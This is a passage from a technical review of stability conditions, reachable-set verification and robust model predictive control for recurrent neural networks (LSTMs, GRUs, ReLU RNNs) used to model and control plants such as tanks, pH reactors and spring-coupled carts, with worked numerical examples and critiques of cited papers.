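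Training a model to be stable can even make it more accurate. *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2025) models a shrink tunnel, an industrial oven that tightens plastic film around packs of bottles. An LSTM trained to be ISS predicted the oven's temperatures better than an ordinary LSTM, an ordinary GRU and a physics-based model. This is likely because the oven is itself stable, so the stability penalty steered training away from unstable models, which could not describe it correctly.

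The least favourable result comes from Silverbox, an electronic circuit that imitates a mass on a nonlinear spring. De Carli and colleagues tried many network sizes on recorded data from the circuit. On one standard test, their best stable GRU had a typical error of 24.4 millivolts and their stable minimal gated unit 6.9. They cite 2.8 millivolts for an unconstrained GRU from another study. Even allowing for differences between the two studies, an error about two and a half times as large is hard to call marginal, which is how the 2026 paper describes its own network's loss of accuracy.

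Silverbox is a vibrating system, which may explain the difficulty. In an oscillator, the difference between two runs moves back and forth between position and velocity as it slowly fades. The published conditions require the largest difference in any hidden unit to shrink at every step. A network can meet these conditions and still oscillate, but in fewer ways.

### What a controller gains from δISS

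The definition of δISS contains a robustness bound. If two runs start from the same hidden state and their inputs never differ by more than d, the β term vanishes and their states never differ by more than γ(d). For a GRU that meets the condition, γ(d) = c · d/(1 − a), where a and c follow from the weights. Multiplying γ(d) by ‖U_o‖ gives a bound on the difference between the predicted outputs. This bound covers every input sequence in the permitted range, including untested ones, so it meets the Milan group's demand for robustness.

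In a δISS model, an unknown starting state also has no lasting effect. If an engineer starts such a model of the tank with an arbitrary hidden state, the first predictions are wrong, but the error due to that choice shrinks at least as fast as a^k. For the single unit with weight 0.5, less than one per cent of the error remains after seven steps. With weight 1.5, a starting state with the wrong sign could make the predictions permanently wrong.

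State estimation becomes easier for the same reason. If the plant behaves like the trained LSTM but starts from an unknown hidden state, the engineer can run a copy of the network with the same inputs, and the copy's state will converge to the true state without using any measurements. Terzi and colleagues improve on this by feeding the difference between measured and predicted output into the copy's gates, multiplied by adjustable gains. An optimiser chooses gains that make a worst-case bound on the error shrink quickly. A valid choice always exists, because setting the gains to zero gives the plain copy.

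They use this observer and the δISS property to build an MPC, and prove that the loop converges to its target while respecting limits on the input. The proof assumes that the LSTM describes the plant exactly. ISS is also used as the starting point for estimating a network's range of outputs from random runs.

### Bounds too loose to use

A network can satisfy the GRU condition comfortably and still have a useless robustness bound. One example is a GRU with one unit, no biases and weights W_r = 0.8, U_r = 0.6, W_f = U_f = 0.4 and W_z = U_z = 0.3. The left side of the condition is 0.47 and the right side is 0.60, so the network is δISS. The constants are a = 0.955 and c = 0.70, which gives γ(d) = 15.5 d.

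This network could predict the level in the two-metre tank, with its state from −1 to 1 representing levels from 0 to 2 m and its input from −1 to 1 representing inflows from 0 to 10 litres a second. If the inflow changes by 0.25 litres a second, the bound allows the predicted level to change by up to 77 cm. When the inflow rises from 5 to 5.25 litres a second, the prediction settles less than 6 cm higher. The bound on the starting state is also loose. It allows about a hundred steps for a starting error to fall to one per cent of its original size, but near the middle of the range the network needs about eleven.

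The slack comes from adding up worst cases that cannot occur together. The proof computes a with the update gate at its largest value and c with the same gate at its smallest. It also uses each function's steepest slope at every point. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) likewise attributes the conservatism of the GRU conditions to worst-case norms and to slope limits that must hold everywhere.

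Longer memory also tightens the stability condition in other network families. For an NNARX network with one hidden layer and tanh units, the condition in the appendix of the 2022 survey by Bonassi and colleagues requires the product of two weight norms to stay below 1/√N, where N is the number of past samples in the state. The limit is 0.5 with four samples and 0.2 with twenty-five.

The same survey recommends estimating γ numerically from a large number of simulated runs once the network is known to be δISS. For the one-unit GRU, this would give a figure much closer to 6 cm than to 77 cm. However, the result would depend on which runs the engineer simulated, and the bound would no longer be guaranteed to hold for every input.

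### Conditions that relax the originals

D'Amico, La Bella and Farina, also from Milan, derived a δISS condition for a class of RNNs. The condition is less conservative than earlier ones, and for some architectures it becomes a linear matrix inequality (LMI), a convex condition on matrices that a standard solver can check or impose.

A two-unit network without gates shows how a matrix condition can help. Let x(k+1) = tanh(W x(k) + u(k)), where the rows of W are (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). Unit 2 receives nothing from unit 1, and its gap at least halves at every step. Once that gap has gone, unit 1's gap does the same, so the network is δISS. But the first row of W sums to 2.5, so a test that requires row sums below 1 rejects the network. If we count a gap in unit 2 eight times as heavily as one in unit 1, the row sums become 0.75 and 0.5 and the network passes. An LMI solver can search for such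 weightings automatically.

Gates make this approach harder to apply. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis* describes another less conservative method, based on integral quadratic constraints, which bound how a nonlinear function relates its inputs to its outputs over time. That method covers only RNNs without gates.

For LSTMs, the 2025 paper by De Carli and colleagues simplifies the ISS condition to

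σ̄_f + σ̄_i ‖U_c‖ < 1

with ‖U_c‖ now the largest row sum. The output gate has disappeared, so the penalty involves fewer weights, which they expect to make training steadier. Fewer weights do not mean a weaker requirement. In an LSTM with one unit, both ways of measuring U_c give the same number, and dropping the factor σ̄_o, which is below 1, makes the condition stricter. With all three gate bounds at 0.7 and U_c = 0.5, the older condition gives 0.945 and passes the network, while the newer one gives 1.05 and rejects it. With more units, either condition may be the easier to meet. The newer one also establishes only ISS, so it provides neither the robustness bound nor the convergence of two runs from different starting states.

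The minimal gated unit needs two thirds as many weights as a GRU with the same number of hidden units, which helps when the controller runs on a small embedded processor. Its δISS condition resembles the GRU's but is hard to satisfy at the start of training, because the usual initial weights already put the bound on its gate above 0.73.

De Carli and colleagues therefore tried two additions to the penalty. The first, a warm start, adjusts the initial weights until they meet the condition. It raised the median share of training epochs spent in the stable region from 80 to 85 per cent. The second reduces the recurrent weights after each update so that the network is ISS throughout training. It raised the share above 90 per cent but reduced accuracy considerably. The final network was δISS in every case, so these percentages describe how smoothly training went, not whether the result is safe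 to use.

### Plants that do not forget

With a constant input, a δISS network settles to the same equilibrium wherever it starts, but many plants do not. For example, a reactor that generates its own heat can have a cool and a hot steady state for the same coolant flow, with an unstable one in between at which engineers may want to operate. In their survey, Bonassi and colleagues advise against imposing the stability condition on models of plants with locally unstable equilibria, since those models may be poor.

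Even a simple tank can be unsuitable for this method. If a pump, rather than a drain, empties the tank at a fixed rate, two such tanks whose levels start a metre apart will stay a metre apart under the same inflow. In a δISS model, the effect of the starting level must die out, so the model's long-range predictions for this tank will be wrong however much data it receives. Regional conditions loosen this requirement somewhat by certifying stability in only part of the state space. Recurrent equilibrium networks offer a more flexible way to build stability into a model.

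The engineer must therefore know that the plant is δISS before training begins. For the four tanks, Bonassi and colleagues checked this in simulation, using 2,000 random starting states and input sequences. Engineers cannot run 2,000 random experiments on a working plant, so they must judge from physical reasoning and past recordings.

### Stable and wrong

Because δISS is a property of the network's equations, a network can have it and still misrepresent the plant. Change one sign in the first example:

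x(k+1) = tanh(0.5 x(k) − u(k))

This network is δISS with the same β and γ, and the effect of its initial state fades just as quickly. If x stands for the water level and u for the inflow, the network predicts that opening the valve lowers the water. Test data would reveal such a large error immediately, but could miss a similar error that occurs only near the rim, where operators rarely let the water rise. An MPC using such a model to lower the level from 1.8 m would open the valve, measure a higher level ten seconds later, and open the valve further.

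## Checking what a trained network can output

A stability proof bounds a network's outputs, but often too loosely to be useful. If the earlier single unit x(k+1) = tanh(0.5 x(k) + u(k)) starts at 0 and its inputs stay between −0.5 and 0.5, the bound γ(s) = 2s allows any state from −1 to 1, which is already the range of tanh. In fact, the unit can only reach states between −0.46 and 0.46 after one step and between −0.62 and 0.62 after two, and it never goes beyond ±0.69.

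A system's reachable set contains every state or output it can reach from given starting states and inputs. For a network that predicts the level in the two-metre tank, the Milan group in effect requires proof that every predicted level in the reachable set lies between 0 and 2 m.

For the single unit, the largest input always produces the largest state, so one calculation per step finds the set. This doesn't work for networks with several units and gates, because the same input can raise one unit's state and lower another's. Engineers can then either run the network many times with random inputs, accepting a small probability that another run will leave the range they observed, or restrict themselves to networks simple enough for an exact calculation.

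### Bounding the outputs with random runs

Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, chose random runs. An ISS network has a bounded reachable set, but they warned that the bound derived from its weights may be excessively conservative. They turned instead to the scenario approach, which Campi and colleagues published in 2009 for optimisation problems with infinitely many constraints. It works as follows:

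1. Choose a time horizon, a set of starting states and a class of input sequences, with a probability distribution over each.
2. Choose a shape for the bound, such as an interval or a ball, and leave its size open.
3. Draw S starting states and S input sequences at random, and run the network once for each pair.
4. Find the smallest size at which the shape contains every output from every run.

For the tank, the shape could be an interval centred on 1 m. If the prediction furthest from 1 m in any run is 1.83 m, the interval must extend 0.83 m to either side, so the estimated set is 0.17 to 1.83 m.

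The guarantee depends on the number of runs. If

S ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

then, with confidence 1 − β, a new run from the same distributions has a probability of at most ε of leaving the set at any point in the horizon. The two probabilities refer to different events. ε is the share of future runs that may leave the set, while β is the chance that the S runs happened to be so unrepresentative that the true share is larger than ε.

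Bonassi and colleagues used ε = 0.01 and β = 0.000001. They needed at least 200 × (ln 1,000,000 + 1) ≈ 2,963.1 runs, which rounds up to 2,964.

A direct calculation shows why 2,964 runs are enough. The estimated set is too small only if all S runs stay below the deviation from 1 m that a run has a 1% chance of exceeding. The probability of this is 0.99^S, which for 2,964 runs is about one in ten trillion, far below the one-in-a-million limit used in the formula. By this argument, 1,375 runs would be enough. The formula gives a larger number because it covers a whole family of problems. The 1 in it is the number of quantities that the optimiser adjusts, which here is only the size of the shape.

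This argument does not depend on the network's weights, its number of units or the length of the horizon, so the method works for an LSTM of any size, provided an engineer can carry out the runs. Lowering β to one in a billion gives greater confidence and raises the number of runs only to 4,345. Allowing a smaller share of violations takes many more runs, since lowering ε to 0.001 raises the number to 29,632.

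### A test on an LSTM that predicts pH

The test plant was a simulated pH reactor like that of Terzi and colleagues. A valve sets the alkaline flow, and the acid and buffer flows act as disturbances. Bonassi and colleagues trained an LSTM with five cells to predict the pH, using 4,400 samples taken ten seconds apart. They imposed an ISS condition as a hard constraint, which their MATLAB optimiser supports. On 2,250 validation samples, the network reached a fit of 98 per cent once the effect of its wrong starting state had faded.

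Each verification run lasted 2,000 steps, or about five and a half hours of plant time. The input stayed at a random level for between 300 and 2,000 seconds, then jumped to another random level. Each of the ten numbers in the LSTM's state started between −0.1 and 0.1. Bonassi and colleagues repeated the procedure for ten input ranges, from a tenth of the permitted range to all of it, and did the same with the reactor simulator in place of the network.

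The bounds for the network and the simulator were nearly the same. Both had a radius of about 1, where 1 is the largest deviation from the average in the data. So for this class of inputs, the LSTM very rarely predicts a pH that the simulated reactor would never produce.

A network whose outputs cover the correct range might still predict the right values at the wrong times. For example, if positive and negative inputs are equally likely, the outputs of the wrong-sign unit x(k+1) = tanh(0.5 x(k) − u(k)) cover exactly the same range as those of the correct unit. Comparing ranges cannot distinguish the two units, so an engineer also needs to check the fit on validation data, which can.

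A violation probability of one per cent per run also adds up over a year, which contains almost 1,600 periods of five and a half hours. If the plant's operation resembled the sampled runs, the guarantee would allow about sixteen of those periods to include a prediction outside the set. Reducing this to one such period per 100,000 hours, the failure target used earlier as an example, would take about 533,000 runs. That many runs is feasible for a network with five cells, but the guarantee would still apply to predictions and not to failures of the plant.

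### Inputs that the samples leave out

The guarantee covers only runs from the distribution the engineer sampled. Bonassi and colleagues state the condition that the class of inputs must match how the plant is operated.

A slightly different tank shows what happens otherwise. Its valve admits up to 7.4 litres a second, and its drain lets out half that much when the water level is 1 m. Suppose a network predicts the level perfectly, and an engineer tests the network with inflows drawn uniformly from 0 to 7.4 litres a second every ten seconds. High and low inflows largely cancel out, so the level mostly stays within about 20 cm of 1 m. But if an operator opens the valve fully and leaves it open, the tank overflows after about six minutes. A random run would show this only if it included about 35 very high inflows almost in a row, which wouldn't happen in any realistic number of runs. The engineer's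 guarantee would be mathematically correct, but the operator would get no warning of the overflow.

The 2,964 runs of the reactor test used random inputs that changed at most once every five minutes, whereas an MPC can move the valve at every ten-second step. An MPC also searches for inputs with a low predicted objective value, and it may settle on inputs for which the network's predictions are wrong. The runs therefore provide little evidence about the network's outputs under an MPC.

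Engineers could make the sampling closer to real use by drawing random pH targets and disturbances and letting the MPC choose the valve settings. Each run would then require 2,000 optimisations, so 2,964 runs would require nearly six million. At a tenth of a second each, that is about a week of computing, which seems reasonable for a guarantee about the inputs the network will actually receive. The runs would also need a simulation of the plant, and the result would depend on its accuracy.

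Deliberate tampering is harder to cover, because an attacker who alters a sensor signal looks for the rare sequence that causes harm. The probability of drawing that sequence at random is therefore a poor measure of the risk.

### Networks made of switches

An exact method has to account for every input and starting state, however unlikely. This is possible for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes max(0, s) from its input s, so it is off and outputs 0 when s is negative, and is on and outputs s when s is positive. Once we fix which units are on, the whole network is a linear function, which turns flat-sided sets into other flat-sided sets.

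The calculation is difficult because there can be so many on/off patterns. If the input to a unit lies between 0.2 and 3 for all permitted starting states, the unit is always on. If it lies between −1 and 3, the unit may be on or off, and the calculation has to follow both cases. With n such units, there can be up to 2ⁿ patterns. According to Everett's (2021) tutorial on feedforward networks, *Neural Network Verification in Control*, exact analysis of ReLU networks is NP-complete and often prohibitively slow for networks of reasonable size.

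Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, store all the cases in a single object, a hybrid zonotope. An ordinary zonotope consists of a centre and several sliders, each of which moves a point along a fixed direction by an amount between −1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope adds switches, which take only the values −1 and 1, and linear equations that the settings must satisfy:

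Z = { c + G ξ + H η : A ξ + B η = b }

Here c is the centre, ξ contains the sliders and η the switches. The matrices G and H hold the directions, and A, B and b define the equations. For example, 1 + 0.1 ξ + 0.7 η describes two separate bands of water level, from 0.2 to 0.4 m and from 1.6 to 1.8 m. A single interval covering both would also include the 1.2 m between them. Each ReLU that may be on or off adds one switch, four sliders and three equations, and the other ReLUs add none.

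Memory complicates the calculation because, at each step, a hidden unit combines its new input with the previous hidden state, and both depend on the same starting state. If the method treats them as independent, it includes combinations that no run can produce. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but subtracting the interval from itself gives everything from −1 to 1. Zhang and Xu avoid this by carrying the equations for the input and the hidden state along together, so that the method pairs only values with a common starting state.

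For each step t, their algorithm produces a set of pairs, each containing a starting state and the state that follows from it at step t. An engineer can keep the pairs that start in a given box to see where the system can go from there, or keep those that end in a given region to see which starting states lead to it.

### Two carts and two small networks

Zhang and Xu demonstrate the method on two carts with springs and dampers. The plant has four states, the position and velocity of each cart, and the controller applies a force to each cart. They designed an MPC to bring the carts to rest at an equilibrium, then trained two RNNs on randomly generated sequences. One RNN, with four hidden units, models the carts, and the other, with eight, models the MPC. Connecting the two gives a closed loop with twelve hidden units and a time step of 0.1 seconds.

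The first cart starts anywhere between −1.5 and −1 and the second between 0.5 and 1, each with a velocity between 0.25 and 0.5. Zhang and Xu compute the reachable set up to step 5, where step 1 is the start. The number of ReLUs that may be on or off grows as follows:

| Step | Time since start | ReLUs that may be on or off | Patterns at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 s | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 5 | 32 |
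| 4 | 0.3 s | 6 | 64 |
| 5 | 0.4 s | 9 | 512 |

With nine switches, the set at step 5 is exact and consists of at most 512 flat-sided pieces. To check safety, a solver looks for a point in both this set and an unsafe region. This is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver must repeat this check at every step. If it finds no such point at any step, no starting state in the box leads to the unsafe region within the horizon.

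The counts are low because the box is small and the horizon short. They rise by two per step on average. If that continued, step 100 would need about 200 switches, which have more possible patterns than any computer could list. Solvers can usually discard most patterns without examining them, so the calculation might still succeed. However, Zhang and Xu report no run times and no experiments with larger networks or longer horizons. They list computational efficiency as future work.

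### Relaxing some of the switches

An engineer can shorten the calculation by giving up some precision. Take a ReLU with an input between −1 and 3. Its graph is a bent line, flat up to 0 and then rising to 3. We can replace the line with a triangle whose corners are the line's two ends and its bend. This removes the switch from the calculation, but the triangle includes points that are not on the line. At an input of 0, it allows any output from 0 to 0.75, while the ReLU outputs exactly 0.

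Zhang and Xu use the area of the triangle to decide which units to treat exactly. For an input range from α to β, with α below 0 and β above it, the area is −αβ/2. The unit above has an area of 1.5, while a unit with inputs between −0.1 and 3 has an area of only 0.15 and is a better candidate for relaxation. They rank all the undecided units in the network over all time steps, keep a switch for the N_b units with the largest areas, and relax the rest. They note that most earlier methods rank units one layer at a time. The area is only a rule of thumb, since a small triangle early in the calculation could have a large effect later.

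The relaxed set always contains the exact one, so a proof of safety based on it is valid. Raising N_b never makes the set larger, and the set becomes exact once N_b reaches the number of undecided units. Zhang and Xu show this with a network of ten hidden units that imitates an MPC pushing a frictionless mass. The set at step 5 shrinks as they raise N_b through five values. For the carts, they compare the exact sets with relaxed ones that keep only two switches.

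If a relaxed set overlaps the unsafe region, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain real states or only states that the triangles added. The engineer can raise N_b, or divide the starting box and analyse the parts separately. Everett reviews several ways of dividing it. Dividing the box can shrink the triangles. In the unit with inputs between −1 and 3, if half of the starting box gives inputs from −1 to 1 and the other half gives inputs from 1 to 3, the triangle's area falls from 1.5 to 0.5 in the first half and to zero in the second.

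In a closed loop, a network's outputs at one step influence its inputs at the next. According to Everett, overestimates therefore also compound over time, even for networks without memory.

### Working backwards from an unsafe region

Zhang and Xu also use the pairs to work backwards from an unsafe region to the starting states that lead to it. They declare a small region near the carts' equilibrium unsafe and compute which states in the starting box reach it at step 5. Calculating forwards from these states then gives the complete set of unsafe sequences.

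A backward calculation is more useful to a designer than a failed proof because it shows where the controller needs work. It usually takes more computation than a forward calculation, which can begin with the small starting box. A backward calculation typically requires pairs for the whole range of states, and a larger range leaves more units undecided. Zhang and Xu therefore suggest checking safety forwards and using backward sets when the check fails.

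The advantage of an exact method over sampling is clearest with backward sets, because the exact calculation finds the unsafe part of the starting box however small it is. If one ten-thousandth of the box leads to the unsafe region and all starting states are equally likely, 2,964 random starts have about a 74 per cent chance of missing every unsafe one. The guarantee from the scenario approach would still be correct, because one in ten thousand is well below its limit of one in a hundred.

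Whether an engineer should prefer the exact or the probabilistic result depends on how the plant's starting states arise. If they vary by chance, a small probability of failure may be acceptable, and the engineer can reduce it with more runs. If operators always start the plant the same way, or someone might deliberately choose a bad starting state, that probability means little and only the exact result helps. The exact result is available only for small networks built from ReLUs.

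### Unrolling, invariants and star sets

Before hybrid zonotopes, researchers tried several other ways of handling the recurrence. In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) unrolled the RNN into a feedforward network and proved that the two give the same output for every input sequence of length n.

The layers have to pass later inputs along until they are needed, and Akintunde and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. "Input on Start" multiplies all inputs by their weights at the beginning and carries the results. "Input on Demand" carries the raw inputs and multiplies each one when it is needed. For an RNN with eight hidden units and one input, twenty steps take 1,680 nodes with Input on Start and 350 with Input on Demand. In both cases only 160 nodes compute hidden states, and the rest pass values on. The difference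 shrinks, and can reverse, when the network has many inputs and few hidden units.

They then combine the unrolled controller, the equations of its environment and the negation of the desired property into a mixed-integer linear program. For example, the property might be that a cart is at most 10 units from the start of its track after five steps. Any solution to the program describes a run that violates the property, so if no solution exists, the property holds for every run of that length. The method requires ReLUs and an environment that linear constraints can at least approximately describe.

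The controller in this work acts on an environment and receives new observations in return, so Zhang and Xu are inaccurate when they present the work as an analysis of isolated networks without feedback. Zhang and Xu add the backward calculation and a way to avoid the unrolling.

To limit the computation that unrolling requires, Hosseini and Lomuscio, in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, wrote the recurrent equations directly into the mixed-integer program without first building a feedforward network. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, report that the resulting problems were still often too hard to solve. They therefore begin with a fast calculation that carries an upper and a lower bound for each quantity from step to step. Sometimes these bounds are enough to prove the property.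 If not, they can still determine whether some ReLUs are on or off, which leaves fewer for the exact calculation to resolve.

This method was faster than the earlier ones in every case, by up to a factor of ten, on simulated tasks from Gymnasium and PettingZoo, two public collections for reinforcement learning. The number of variables in the exact calculation grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the solving time can grow much faster because each additional switch may double the number of patterns.

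All the calculations described so far stop at a fixed number of steps, but a chemical plant may run for months. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) avoided unrolling by looking for invariants, statements that remain true from one step to the next. A single ReLU shows the principle:

h(k+1) = max(0, 0.5 h(k) + u(k))

Suppose h starts at 0 and u never exceeds 1. We guess that h never exceeds 2. This is true at the start, and if h is at most 2 at one step, it is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 at the next, so it is always true. The proof takes one line however many steps it covers. For larger networks, it is much harder to find an invariant that is both true and tight enough to be useful. According to Zhang and Xu, this approach scales better than unrolling, but accumulated overestimates can make the result inconclusive.

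Hosseini and colleagues also use invariants to prove properties without a time limit, such as that a system always stays in a safe region. Another technique is to search for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state and can repeat that loop forever. They prove that no algorithm can decide every question of this kind, so for some controllers the search will end without an answer. For any fixed number of steps, an answer can always be found in principle.

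Tran and colleagues (2023) passed star sets through the network one step at a time. A star set contains the points reached by adding a weighted combination of fixed directions to a centre, with linear constraints on the weights. When a ReLU can be on or off within the set, an exact calculation splits the star in two, so the number of stars can double with each such unit. Choi and colleagues (2025) introduced a sparse form to make the method faster. For the carts, a hybrid zonotope also describes up to 512 pieces, but it keeps them in one object, and the solver determines which ones matter. This postpones the work and may reduce it, but Zhang and Xu publish no timings to show by how much.

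### What the exact result covers

Zhang and Xu calculate exact sets for simple recurrent layers with ReLUs. Their exact method does not cover LSTMs and GRUs, because the gates in these networks use smooth functions and multiply changing quantities by one another. Zhang and Xu write that the method extends to other functions through approximation, but the sets would then not be exact. The exact method therefore does not cover most of the networks for which the Milan group derived stability conditions, and the scenario approach remains the practical choice for them.

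The calculation also assumes that all hidden states start at zero, which is true when someone has just switched the controller on. After an hour of operation, the hidden state depends on everything that has happened since, so a proof that starts from zero does not cover the next half second. Zhang and Xu mention that the method can handle other starting values, but an engineer would first have to find out which ones occur, which leads back to the problem of describing the feasible hidden states.

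For control, the most important limitation is that the calculation uses the four-unit network in place of the carts themselves. Some alternatives represent the plant more directly. Hosseini and colleagues describe the environment with linear constraints that permit several possible next states, so an engineer could include some uncertainty about the plant's response. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, work from the plant's differential equations. They compute, for every state, how close the plant will come to failure under the worst disturbances and sensor errors. They propose this because approximations such as zonotopes can be too loose to certify a safe system, and they apply it to a taxiing aircraft and a rover.

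Their controllers, however, have no memory. Analyzing a recurrent controller would require adding its hidden state to the state of the plant. Engineers usually do this kind of analysis on a grid. With 50 points per dimension, the four states of the carts need about six million grid points. Adding the eight hidden units of Zhang and Xu's controller would raise this to more than 10²⁰.

Zhang and Xu's numbers give reason to check how accurately the substitute network models the carts. To reach the unsafe region, the first cart has to move from −1 or further left to at least −0.1 in 0.4 seconds, which requires an average speed of at least 2.25. Yet it starts at a speed of no more than 0.5 and arrives at no more than 0.12. Very strong forces could accelerate and brake a real cart that sharply, but the network may also predict motion that the carts' equations do not allow. In that case, the backward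 set contains starting states that are harmless in reality. The paper gives no figure for how closely the four-unit network follows the carts.

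## Guarantees when the model does not match the plant

Like Zhang and Xu's calculation for the carts, controller design often substitutes a model for the plant. An engineer proves that a controller is stable with an RNN model and then connects the controller to the plant. As Everett notes, the model and the plant usually differ, and the difference can make the real loop unstable.

### Two stable systems and an unstable loop

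Let d be the difference between a tank's level and its target. A trained network predicts

d(k+1) = 0.8 d(k) + u(k)

where u is the change in level that the controller makes with the valve in one step. This model is stable, because a fifth of any deviation disappears at every step even if the controller does nothing. With the rule u(k) = −0.8 d(k), the model reaches the target in a single step.

Now suppose the real valve sticks and responds two steps late. The tank is still stable when left alone, but under the same rule a deviation of +10 cm becomes −12 cm after five steps, +14 cm after nine and −18 cm after thirteen, because the valve keeps correcting deviations that have already gone. The swings grow until the valve reaches its limits.

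If the valve were only one step late, the swings would die out. Engineers therefore need to know how much mismatch a loop can tolerate. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) derives bounds on this mismatch for MPC designed on a substitute model and run on the true plant, with quadratic costs like the one in the tank example. Prediction errors accumulate over a longer horizon, but the paper proves that stability counteracts this build-up, so the bounds hold for every horizon length.

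### Leaving room for the error

If an engineer can bound the mismatch, constraint tightening keeps the plant within its limits. Suppose a level must stay between 0 and 10, and the real level never differs from the predicted one by more than 0.4. The controller then keeps the predicted level between 0.4 and 9.6, so the real level stays between 0 and 10. If the mismatch could be as large as 5, the predicted level would have to stay at exactly 5, and the controller would have no freedom to change it.

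The bound of 0.4 has to hold at every future step. If at each step the model is wrong by at most 0.1 and the loop multiplies the existing gap by a factor a, the gap can reach 0.1/(1 − a), which is 0.4 when a is 0.75 and 5 when a is 0.98. The same model error can be harmless in one loop and make control impossible in another. Designers therefore want the whole loop to be δISS, with gaps that shrink quickly.

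Tube-based MPC applies this idea. The controller plans a path for the model as if there were no mismatch. It then adds a correction proportional to the gap between the plant and the planned path, which keeps the plant inside a band, or tube, around the path. The correction uses some of the valve's range, so the plan must also leave room in that range. If a gap of 0.4 requires a correction of 0.2, the planned valve settings must stay at least 0.2 from each end of the range.

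### Plants that no controller can always rescue

A guarantee for every starting state is sometimes impossible. Take a reactor that generates its own heat, and let x be the deviation from its target temperature:

x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) − tanh(x(k))

Without cooling, the temperature's deviation from its target grows by 20 per cent at every step. The cooling can remove at most one degree per step. From 3 degrees above target, the temperature falls to 2.6 and then 2.1 degrees above, and eventually returns to the target. From 6 degrees above, it rises to 6.2 and then 6.4. Above 5 degrees, the reaction adds more than one degree per step, so the temperature keeps rising even at full cooling, and a more aggressive control rule would not help.

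Global conditions can also fail when the controller contains an integrator, which adds up past errors and moves the input until the error is gone. Engineers often use integrators to remove the steady offset that a wrong model causes. La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2025) explain in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* that their global condition requires the loop to be stable even without the contribution of the network's tanh-like units, since that contribution is bounded and hardly matters when the state is very large. Without that contribution, nothing makes the integrator's stored sum decay, so no loop with an integrator can meet the condition.

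La Bella and colleagues therefore derive regional guarantees, which hold only for starting states in a computed set. From any of those states, the loop stays in the set and converges to its target.

### How a matrix condition finds the safe set

For the reactor, we can find the set by hand. Let q(x) = x − tanh(x), which is the part of the cooling lost because tanh levels off. The equation becomes

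x(k+1) = 0.2 x(k) + q(x(k))

As long as x lies between −1.9 and 1.9, q is at most half as large as x, and each step shrinks the deviation to at most 0.7 times its previous size. If we extend the range to ±4.9, q can be almost 0.8 times as large as x, and the factor rises to 0.996. The larger range is still safe, but the guaranteed recovery is very slow. Near ±5, the factor reaches 1 and the guarantee no longer holds. In this simple case, the method finds nearly all the starting states from which the reactor can recover.

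A network has several hidden units, so the safe set becomes an ellipsoid, the set of states x with xᵀS⁻¹x ≤ 1. The matrix S determines its size and shape. La Bella and colleagues impose two requirements on it:

- From any state in the ellipsoid except the target, the next state lies in a smaller ellipsoid of the same shape, for every activation function within the assumed bounds.
- The ellipsoid lies entirely within the region where those bounds hold.

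Once the bounds are fixed, both requirements are LMIs, so a solver can search for the S that gives the largest ellipsoid and choose the feedback gains at the same time. The method works only if the loop is stable very close to the target, in which case a small enough safe set always exists.

They offer two versions. The first compares each activation function with a hard saturation and needs a single LMI. The second, like the reactor calculation, tries one range after another and solves an LMI for each. When both succeed, the first gives the larger set. In their tests, however, the first had numerical problems for networks with more than three states, while the second found a controller at every size tried, up to fifty states.

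They tested both on a simulated pH reactor with an integrator in the loop. The model was an echo state network with three states, trained and validated on 30,000 samples taken 25 seconds apart. The global condition produced no controller, but both regional versions did. Tuning the controller to suppress disturbances more strongly gave a smoother response to a target of pH 7, with less overshoot, but a smaller safe set.

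The theory assumes that the network represents the plant accurately, but this one's fit on validation data was only 73 per cent, so its typical error was about a quarter of the normal variation in pH. La Bella and colleagues argue that the guarantee has some robustness, because stable equilibria tolerate small disturbances and because the result covers every activation function within the bounds. The second argument applies to a slightly different tanh, but not to wrong weights or a missing delay. Their theorem does not specify how much model error is acceptable.

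### A margin for the pH reactor

Ravasio, La Bella and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties*, account for model error explicitly by describing the plant as an RNN plus a disturbance, with noise on the measured output. The disturbance and the noise may each take any value within a known ellipsoid. The RNN can therefore be wrong, provided its error stays within the disturbance's ellipsoid.

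The design has four parts:

1. An LMI gives the correction gains of an observer for the hidden state, and an ellipsoid that the estimation error never leaves.
2. A second LMI gives the feedback gain that makes the loop δISS, and an ellipsoid for the gap between the estimated state and the planned one.
3. The designer tightens the plant's limits to leave room for both ellipsoids.
4. At every step, an MPC plans within the tightened limits. Its plan must end in a safe set around the target, where simple feedback would be enough.

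The designer first tries to make the loop stable for all states. If the solver finds no solution, the designer narrows the range of hidden-unit inputs that the proof covers and tries again. The MPC must then keep those inputs within the range. Narrowing the range makes the main matrix condition easier to satisfy, but it also shrinks the set of safe states, and the disturbances still have to fit inside that set. If the disturbances are too large, there is no solution for that target.

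Because the feedback provides stability, the engineer does not have to train the network to be stable. The method can therefore also handle plants that are unstable on their own, unlike the stability penalty used with LSTMs and GRUs.

Ravasio and colleagues prove that if the MPC finds a plan at the first step, it will find one at every later step. In that case, the plant's real input and output stay within their limits, and the output converges to a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on the two ellipsoids. Unlike the other proofs about RNN models described so far, this one would apply to a real plant if its assumptions about the disturbances held there.

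The benchmark is another simulated pH reactor. The controller may set the alkaline flow between 11.2 and 17.2 millilitres a second, and the pH must stay between 5.94 and 9.13. The RNN has eight states and five tanh units. Each time step lasts 15 seconds, and noise on the measured output stays within ±0.01.

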